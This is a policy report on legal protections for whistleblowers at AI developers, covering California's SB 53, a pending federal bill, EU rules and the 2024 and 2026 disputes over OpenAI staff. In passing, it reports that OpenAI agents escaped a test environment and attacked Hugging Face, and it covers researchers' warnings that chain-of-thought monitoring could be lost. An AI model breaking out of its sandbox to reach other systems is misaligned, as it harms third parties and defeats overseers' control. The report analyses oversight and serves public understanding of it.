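These omissions don't prove that OpenAI is breaking the law. SB 53 requires the company to send the updates, brief its leaders and notify its staff, but it doesn't require a public policy describing any of this. OpenAI could be doing all of it through its hotline software, board papers and an annual e-mail. It would be better evidence of a breach if a covered employee had reported a catastrophic danger and heard nothing for two months, or if a director had never seen a quarterly report.

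AIWI also noticed that OpenAI doesn't restrict who can use the anonymous channel for concerns under SB 53, and took this as a sign that OpenAI regards all its employees as covered. That may be too hopeful, because a company could easily open a hotline to everyone and still argue in court that a dismissed product engineer was never a covered employee.

### What the public will learn

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that his office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a similar report on critical safety incidents.

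The Attorney General's report won't show how well the companies' own channels work, because it will cover only reports that reached the state. A concern that an employee raised only inside the company will appear in the quarterly material for officers and directors, which the law doesn't require anyone to publish. The Attorney General's aggregated figures also may not identify the developers involved. Employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and this exemption protects the employees as well as trade secrets.

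Lawsuits may reveal more, because an employee who claims retaliation has to describe what she reported and what happened next. But SB 53 doesn't ban arbitration clauses, so a contract might require a private hearing instead. A lack of court cases would therefore be poor evidence that nobody had suffered retaliation.

### The gap in federal law

Federal law can leave people unprotected because they reported inside their company first. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, forbids retaliation against people who report securities violations. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that this protection covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AIWI warns AI staff about this requirement if they are thinking of using an internal channel.

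Most safety concerns would fall outside Dodd-Frank because they have nothing to do with securities. But suppose a company tells investors that its models passed every safety test, and an employee knows this is false. If she tells only the compliance team and is fired the next day, she can't use Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation. She would have been safer under that law if she had also written to the Securities and Exchange Commission before she was fired. SB 53, by contrast, protects a covered employee who tells only her manager.

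### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. Legal 500 says that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. They could report two kinds of problem:

- an AI security vulnerability, meaning a weakness that could let someone, such as a foreign power, steal or acquire AI technology
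- an AI violation, which includes breaking federal law on AI and failing to respond properly to a danger the technology may pose

The federal bill would protect people who report inside the company as well as those who go to the authorities. They would need only a reasonable belief to qualify. The bill would also ban contracts, signed before a dispute arises, that force employees into arbitration. According to the copy of the House version on congress.wiki, a worker would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, and the worker's bad faith hadn't caused the delay, the worker could sue in federal court.

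The federal bill differs most from SB 53 in the level of danger it requires. The danger must be "substantial and specific", but there is no minimum number of casualties. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider this standard better suited to uncertain risks. Koch also co-leads AIWI. They give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment and reach another company's systems, as happened at the software platform Hugging Face in 2026. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect such an employee for warning the government.

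SB 53's danger test might not cover that warning, because an intrusion like this might never threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in property. But the law also protects an employee who warns that the company is breaking its own framework, even if the danger falls below that threshold. Sayidali and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

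The bill has not passed, and Legal 500 still listed it as pending on 5 November. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment would add contractors, although Legal 500 describes the original bill as already covering independent contractors. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects, but the attempt failed.

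The defence bill may be the last chance to pass federal whistleblower protections this year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still trying to add measures to the bill in November, but it is unclear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

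### The trade-secret objection

The main objection to laws like these is that a report about a dangerous model may reveal trade secrets, which a competitor or a hostile government could use.

LawAI accepts this objection but thinks lawmakers can address it by limiting who receives the information. It recommends a formal government channel, ideally at an agency used to handling sensitive material. Protecting only reports made through that channel would reassure companies further, but it would leave internal reports unprotected.

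SB 53 protects reports to a few officials and to people inside the company, and it keeps the reports out of public records. State officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before they pass a report to legislators or other agencies. Given these limits, the risk to trade secrets is a weak reason to oppose confidential reporting to the Attorney General, though it is a good reason to withhold protection from leaks to competitors or the press.

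An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law still risks a trade-secret lawsuit. SB 53 protects her report but doesn't explicitly give her immunity for revealing trade secrets, and the federal immunity doesn't cover reports of this kind. A court might treat the lawsuit as retaliation, but she can't be sure of that. If she also suspects a breach of the company's framework, saying so in the report would make the federal immunity much more likely to apply.

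### Other states

Employees in New York and Illinois may have broader protection than most employees in California. According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception, because its whistleblower law covers dangers that break no law and, as LawAI notes, isn't limited to employees of AI companies. A product engineer in Chicago who found a model helping with a pathogen could therefore have a claim that one in San Francisco would lack.

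New York and Illinois also have newer laws on frontier AI, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. The Illinois protection comes from general employment law, so it doesn't depend on SB 315.

Utah came close to passing its own version, HB 286, which would have given whistleblowers at frontier developers a right to sue. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

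### Whether federal law could displace these protections

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* noted that the draft also contained whistleblower protections.

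The two authors later split the draft into separate bills and put its frontier safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, that bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. None of the bill's nine sections deals with whistleblowers.

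SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive the federal bill, since it isn't a rule about transparency, audits or incident reporting. The duty to run an internal channel also seems to fall outside those categories, though a developer might argue that it is a form of incident reporting. The federal bill also preserves generally applicable laws, which should include section 1102.5 and the Illinois whistleblower law.

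The bill could still weaken SB 53 indirectly. Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's transparency rules. If federal law displaced those rules, the employee would have to show a catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 would partly offset this loss, because it also protects people who report violations of federal law, including breaches of any new federal duty to follow a safety framework.

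Trahan has since changed her approach, releasing an outline on 19 November under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues note, but Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and may not need him. The full text of the new version was still unpublished at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

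In September, senators were discussing a different measure that would have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the U.S. Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal SB 53, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law is invalid.

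## The European Union's whistleblower rules for AI companies

The European Union protects whistleblowers at AI companies through a general law that also covers other businesses, such as banks and food producers. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states had to write into their own laws by December 2021. An employee therefore relies on her country's law, which may give more protection than the directive requires.

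Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does and makes retaliation easier to prove. But it covers only concerns that involve a breach of EU rules.

### Employers, workers and deadlines

Private employers with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They can hire an outside firm to operate it, and those with fewer than 250 workers can share the staff who receive and investigate reports. The directive doesn't extend this sharing option to larger employers, so a Dublin subsidiary with 300 workers arguably needs its own channel and can't rely solely on one at a head office in San Francisco.

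The directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, people who work for subcontractors and suppliers, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees. It also protects former workers, job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer because of their connection to the whistleblower. But an employer only has to open its channel to its own workers, so a former employee could have legal protection but no one inside the company to report to. She can still report directly to a public authority.

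The employer must choose an impartial person or department to follow up reports and stay in touch with the people who make them. The directive doesn't define "impartial". Someone who approved a launch would plainly be unsuitable to handle a report about it, but it is less clear whether a compliance officer who works for that person would be unsuitable too.

The employer has seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. It doesn't have to finish an investigation in that time. OpenAI's own targets for misconduct reports are shorter, at two business days and 30 days.

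The directive lets each country decide whether employers must accept anonymous reports. SB 53 is better on this point because it requires large developers to accept them. If an employer in the EU receives an anonymous report and later works out who wrote it, the reporter still has full protection.

The directive makes retaliation easier to prove in court. If an employee shows that she made a report and was then treated badly at work, the court must presume that the treatment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons for what it did. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report probably contributed to her treatment. The directive also prevents employers from using contracts to remove these rights, including through arbitration clauses signed before a dispute, which SB 53 doesn't ban.

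Whistleblowers in the EU also face less risk from trade-secret claims. Disclosing a trade secret is lawful if the whistleblower follows the directive's rules and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to expose a breach.

### How the AI Act comes under the directive

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the European Commission's position was that people making such reports would not automatically be protected until 2 August 2026. Before that date, an employee could use the directive only if her concern also fell into an area it already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

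AIWI disagreed, arguing in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the directive had covered it from the start. The argument now matters mostly to people who reported a breach before August.

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American companies (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for lab staff, the Act's safety requirements cover companies that have used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless they get a waiver. This threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. But the directive protects only employees whose contracts are governed by EU law, so it doesn't protect a San Francisco engineer who reports a breach of the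 Act.

The directive generally doesn't cover concerns about conduct that breaches no rule. It defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the relevant EU rules. Under the second part of that definition, if a company split one model into two just to avoid a safety duty, an employee could report it even if a court might find the split legal. She could also report a reasonable suspicion of a breach, a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to hide a breach. But if she only thinks that a lawful model is too dangerous to release, she would have to look for protection elsewhere.

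National law might protect a whistleblower when EU rules don't, because member states can protect more kinds of report. According to OpenAI's policy, Irish law covers wrongdoing such as endangering health or safety.

The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, so companies can't breach those rules yet. High-risk systems include many hiring tools, and the directive doesn't cover discrimination law. The product engineer whose tool described applicants with foreign-sounding names less favourably would struggle to use the directive today.

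The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the text. If an employee reports that someone hid a bad test result before launch, the company could argue that no breach has happened. The employee could answer that a breach is very likely because the company is about to sell a model without a proper risk assessment. Her argument gets much stronger once the model is on sale.

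### When a worker can go to the press

Workers can report directly to a public authority without telling their employer first. The directive only asks member states to encourage internal reporting where it would work and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation.

Going public is harder. The directive protects someone who does so in three situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and there was no appropriate action in the time allowed.
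- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

Countries with their own laws protecting people who speak directly to the press can keep them.

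### A concealed test result in Dublin

Suppose a researcher works in Dublin for a company that has 200 staff there and already sells its most advanced model in the EU. She discovers that the model failed a test of its safeguards against biological misuse and that her manager left the result out of the risk assessment. On 17 August 2026 she reports this to the compliance team, which never replies.

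She probably qualifies for protection. Companies that offer the most advanced models must evaluate them, then assess and reduce their systemic risks, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A risk assessment that omits a failed test may well breach that duty. Even if it doesn't, she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it does.

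The company should have acknowledged her report by 24 August. It didn't, so the three months it has to give feedback run from that date to 24 November. On the morning of 25 November, she thinks about calling a newspaper.

She should probably wait before going to the newspaper. The company has missed both deadlines, but an employer's silence alone wouldn't protect her if she went public. She must first report to an authority, which could be an Irish one or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The authority then has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If she reports on 25 November and gets no appropriate response, she may be able to go to the newspaper in late February 2027, or in late May if the six-month period applies.

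She would have saved about three months by reporting to the AI Office on the day she told the company. The directive allows this, and it is usually a better plan for anyone who doubts their employer will act.

She might be able to use one of the exceptions. A failed biological safeguard in a model that anyone can buy might be an imminent danger, and the possible harm is certainly irreversible. But a judge would consider whether her belief was reasonable only after she had spoken to the newspaper, and the company would have experts ready to testify that the test was unreliable. The exception for hidden evidence helps her less if she has a copy of the result her manager concealed, because she can give it to the AI Office, which could then act on it.

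Even when she can go public, the rules protect her only for sharing information that she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach. She could tell a journalist that the model failed the test and that her manager left this out, but she would find it much harder to justify handing over the model's answers about how to make a pathogen.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office launched an online channel for whistleblowers, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. According to its web page, the tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to certain AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

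The office aims to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days, and to tell the reporter within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to Pingen. It promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Three staff members receive all the reports, AIWI says, and they need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

The directive does not protect everyone who can use the AI Office's tool. The office also welcomes reports about activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, so an employee can report a model that is dangerous but lawful. People outside the EU can use the tool too. In both cases the office promises confidentiality, but the directive does not protect the reporter if her employer finds out, so she has good reason to stay anonymous.

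A whistleblower should check that she is using the right form, because the AI Office also runs two complaint channels alongside the whistleblower tool. PPC Land notes that both require the complainant's name. In one of them, a company can get access to the file of a complaint against it.

AIWI thinks the tool's protections look strong but acknowledges that it can't verify them in practice. AIWI also gave the AI Office limited advice on the tool's policies, so it is partly judging its own work. The office doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received or what it did about them. Each year, member states must send the Commission any figures they have on reports to their national authorities, but the directive doesn't require figures on reports made inside companies.

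### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risks, which include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Kodama and Chen, the chapter's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

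Signatories agree to maintain channels for staff concerns and to let staff challenge decisions about risk. They must tell workers about their whistleblower protection policy every year and make the policy easy for them to find. An intranet page would be enough, which helps explain how Google and xAI could sign without publishing a full policy.

Companies that sign the code also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if that person reasonably believes the information is true. The promise covers risks as well as breaches, so it fills part of the gap that the directive leaves. But it does not expressly cover someone who has reported only inside the company, and because the code is voluntary, a dismissed employee might not be able to enforce the promise in court.

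The AI Office can now check whether developers do what they agreed to. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The developers' answers do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the office asked about staff reporting or whether xAI, for example, has shown it a working channel.

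### OpenAI's EU appendix

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy has an EU appendix that applies in member states where the company has at least 50 employees. To comply with the law, the appendix gives people there several terms that the main policy doesn't offer to staff elsewhere.

| | Main policy | EU appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Covered persons | Employees, interns, agents, the extended workforce and others who provide services | Also former employees, job applicants, shareholders, suppliers and people who help a reporter |
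| Sharing the reporter's identity | With a few people who need to know | Only authorised staff, unless she explicitly consents or the law requires it |
| Meeting in person | Not promised | Within a reasonable time, if she asks |
| Impartial recipient | Not promised | Compliance |

The consent rule is probably the most valuable of these. It means OpenAI would need a Dublin employee's consent before telling a research lead that she had complained about him, unless he was authorised to handle the report. In San Francisco, an investigator could decide that he needs to know. OpenAI could easily extend this rule to all its staff. Calling Compliance impartial is less valuable, because the appendix doesn't change whom the team reports to.

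The appendix doesn't tell staff in the EU about the legal deadlines of seven days and three months, which apply even to an AI Safety Concern if it involves a breach of the AI Act. It also doesn't name the AI Office or its reporting tool, although the tool had existed for seven weeks when OpenAI issued the policy. The directive requires employers to give clear information about reporting to EU bodies where relevant, though OpenAI may do this in another document.

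The appendix also keeps the main policy's exception for performance management. But the directive lists a negative performance assessment as a possible form of retaliation, so if an employee who had made a report challenged a bad review in court, OpenAI would have to justify it.

The appendix's most serious mistake is about going public. According to the appendix, the law may protect public disclosure if someone has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" and got no appropriate response in time. Under the directive, reporting only internally is not enough. If the researcher in Dublin read that sentence on 25 November and called the newspaper, she could lose her protection.

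## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 and its dismissals of 2026

Two disputes at OpenAI concerned what staff may tell outsiders. The first, in 2024, was over contracts that stopped departing staff from criticising the company and, allegedly, from going freely to regulators. The second, in 2026, was over the dismissal of three safety researchers after they had dealt with people at outside nonprofits. The law is fairly clear on what staff may tell regulators, but much less clear on what they may tell nonprofits.

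### What departing staff had to sign

Journalists revealed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024. To be sure of keeping the equity they had already earned, departing employees had to sign a release giving up legal claims against the company and promising never to criticise it. The agreement was confidential, so they couldn't explain their silence. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, and staff could usually sell them only when the company arranged a sale. The documents also let OpenAI exclude former staff from those sales, so it could put pressure on them without cancelling their equity.

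Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise bound both sides.

Altman admitted that the clause existed. OpenAI says it never used it. Even if that is true, the threat could still have kept former employees quiet, because anyone who stayed silent to protect their savings would have left no record of a penalty.

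### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It alleged that the company had blocked staff from warning regulators about the risks of its technology, according to The Hill's *Senators press OpenAI over safety concerns after whistleblower complaint*. According to Transformer, the nondisclosure agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. The whistleblowers also alleged that staff had to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips.

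These allegations were legally more serious than the ones about criticism. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company therefore can't require a departing employee to ask permission before she writes to the SEC, although it can often pay her not to criticise it in public.

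OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. That may be true of its intentions, but if a contract forbids disclosure in general terms and doesn't mention regulators, an employee could reasonably think it forbids disclosures to regulators too.

Five senators, four Democrats and an independent, soon asked OpenAI to promise not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms it could use to penalise staff for raising concerns, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Senator Grassley wrote to OpenAI a few days later, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about OpenAI's whistleblower protections to judge "whether federal intervention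 may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

It is unclear what became of the complaint. The SEC normally investigates in private and doesn't have to announce when it closes a case, so silence wouldn't mean it had cleared OpenAI.

### What developers now say about these clauses

OpenAI told The Washington Post in July 2024 that it had changed its departure process to remove non-disparagement terms. The same month, Anthropic rejected such clauses in severance agreements. Google has promised not to enforce the lifetime clause in some of its British staff's contracts against people who leave, but has not removed it.

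Meta still enforces the agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams signed. When she appeared on stage in London in late 2025, she stayed silent and gestured to the other speaker whenever the conversation came near Facebook, according to Transformer.

Outsiders can't fully check what the companies say. A promise about standard agreements doesn't cover individually negotiated ones, such as a settlement after a dispute. The best evidence would be the document that a company asked a departing employee to sign.

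The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 criticised it publicly within about ten days. This suggests that they were not bound by a promise of silence, or that they were willing to risk breaking one.

### The dismissals of 2026

Tomek Korbak worked on OpenAI's safety team, while Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on alignment, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works on a task. Developers can read this text to check whether the model is planning something it shouldn't. All three worried that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

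METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to help. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation.

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal story, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). In the chronology below, an event is "documented" if a public document shows it or both sides accept it, and "asserted" if it depends on one side's word or on press reports.

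| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August | METR investigates the Hugging Face attack with Korbak as its technical contact | Documented |
| August | Balesni shares a proposal on AI designs with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it | Asserted by Balesni |
| 1 September | The Information reports that OpenAI's new model, Astra, uses a technique that reveals less of its thinking | Publication documented; OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused" |
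| September | OpenAI investigates the leak, and its security staff ask the three to unlock their personal phones | Investigation documented; phone checks asserted |
| By 1 October | OpenAI dismisses all three | Documented; the reason is disputed |
| 7 October | An OpenAI research leader tells staff that the company "strongly" agrees with the letter's recommendations | Documented |
| 8 October | The researchers publish their letter | Documented |
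| 9 October | OpenAI publicly defends the dismissals | Documented |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats write to Altman, asking for answers by 13 November | Documented; no reply appears to be public |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors, including METR | Documented |

The exact day of the dismissals is uncertain. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives 1 October, but the news also came out that day (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The researchers' letter, which OpenAI had received by 7 October, dates the dismissals to "last week", so they probably happened between 28 September and 1 October.

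### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information. In its first statement, quoted by Common Dreams, it said they had done so "outside established company procedures". It later told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust that the researchers' letter didn't describe. It has not said publicly what the sensitive information was.

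OpenAI has a reasonable case. The designs of its models are among its most closely guarded secrets, and it believed that someone had leaked one. If staff discuss their work with an outsider on Signal, an app that can delete messages, the company can't check later what they said. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

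OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of open criticism. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni, while still at the company, wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi, collects both posts. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, so signing it was probably not enough to get someone dismissed.

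OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That is normal, and publishing the details might reveal the secrets it wants to protect. But keeping the matter private wouldn't prevent OpenAI from writing to the three, who say they never received a written explanation. Balesni publicly invited the company to send them any specific concerns in writing.

### The researchers' account

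All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, in meetings that all took place at 2 p.m. on the same day:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels, and that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He had used both Signal and OpenAI's own Slack to talk to Greenblatt. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.
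- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and had discussed his work with board members and senior executives.
- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. She had received that access for recruiting and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

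OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks she did wrong. She may have handled the information in a way that she denies or hasn't mentioned, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that the reasons given for the dismissals were weak and differed for each person, so they look like pretexts. This is a fair suspicion but not strong proof, because an investigation that examines several people's phones and accounts could find a different problem with each of them. The simultaneous meetings may have been meant to stop the first person from warning the others.

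The researchers also say they had no motive to leak to The Information, because they were trying to persuade rival companies to agree on limits for designs that humans can't monitor, and the article made this harder. That is a plausible reason to doubt that they were the journalists' source. It has no bearing on whether they gave Greenblatt information that OpenAI hadn't cleared, which would be a separate breach.

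Balesni has raised a third possibility, writing that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If OpenAI sincerely but wrongly concluded that the three were leaking, the dismissals would be unjust but not retaliatory. They might also be lawful for staff employed at will.

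### What the outside organisations say

Greenblatt denies that he was the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information, and says he never shares such information with reporters. His denial doesn't cover what the three told him. Some of what he knew would have been confidential anyway, because OpenAI had let him examine its records for METR's inquiry.

Redwood and METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, both said they take confidentiality seriously. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. METR could probably say whether Korbak's messages were normal for that kind of inquiry. But it may owe OpenAI confidentiality and still needs the company's cooperation, so its silence isn't good evidence for either side.

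### What the January policy says about nonprofit evaluators

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy protects good-faith reports to public authorities, but METR and Redwood are not public authorities. The policy would protect the engineer from the earlier examples if she told California's Attorney General that her research lead had stopped a biological test halfway. If she told METR the same thing on her own initiative, OpenAI could treat it as an unauthorised disclosure to a third party, which the policy lists as misconduct.

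The policy supports the dismissals only if the disclosures were unauthorised. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, so he must have been allowed to tell it something. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt. The policy can't show what either man was allowed to share, or through which app. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its internal rules for the Hugging Face inquiry while it was under way.

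OpenAI could have retaliated against the three even if they broke the rules. If a company ignores Signal chats among most of its staff but dismisses the ones who complain about safety, it is using a real breach as a pretext. But the dismissals may not have been retaliation, since an outspoken employee can also leak secrets, and earlier complaints don't excuse that.

The researchers' account contains two complaints, and the policy covers one more clearly than the other. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for warning colleagues about monitoring, it broke its promise not to retaliate. If it dismissed him for being too open with METR, he may not have been "raising a concern", because he was doing a job OpenAI had given him, though perhaps more freely than it wanted. Dismissing him for that would be bad for outside oversight, but the policy doesn't clearly forbid it.

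SB 53 has a similar gap. Korbak probably counts as a covered employee, and the law could protect warnings he gave to his managers. But a court might find a warning about future model designs too general to qualify. The law doesn't protect reports to METR.

Anthropic has a clearer rule. In October 2026 it said that its employees should share information with METR, except for certain categories such as model architectures. Under that rule, the three would still be in trouble if they had described an unreleased design to Greenblatt, but it would be clear that talking freely to METR was itself allowed.

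OpenAI has since given its staff more outsiders to talk to. Its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire allow the assessors to talk to relevant researchers and engineers within an agreed scope. However, Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An employee who told one of them about a skipped test might therefore be going beyond what OpenAI had authorised.

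Apollo also can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The three dismissed researchers object that this arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. The arrangement does protect OpenAI from having a casual remark published as fact, but employees can't rely on it to get a warning to the public.

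### Evidence that could settle the dispute

OpenAI holds most of the useful evidence.

| Evidence | Points towards retaliation if | Points towards ordinary discipline if |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on METR and Signal in force that summer | Managers knew about these contacts and accepted them | OpenAI had clearly forbidden them |
| Treatment of other staff | Less outspoken people did the same and kept their jobs | OpenAI dismissed others for the same conduct |
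| How investigators chose their suspects | They started with people who had complained | Access records pointed to these three |
| Surviving messages to Greenblatt | They contain only what OpenAI had approved | They contain secrets it hadn't approved |
| Wang's requests to IT and her report to the executive | They match her account | They show access that she hid |
| Messages between the people who decided | They complain about the researchers' advocacy | They discuss only the breaches |

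How OpenAI treated other staff is probably the most revealing item. The Journal reports that its security team also questioned other people, so there should be a group to compare the three with. Korbak says that people across Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as basic security. If he is right, some of his former colleagues probably used them too.

Wang's records would be the quickest to check. Her request to remove the access and her message reporting that she had opened the e-mail should both be dated, and they could confirm much of her account without revealing anything about OpenAI's models.

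Because the Signal messages were deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether there was a leak.

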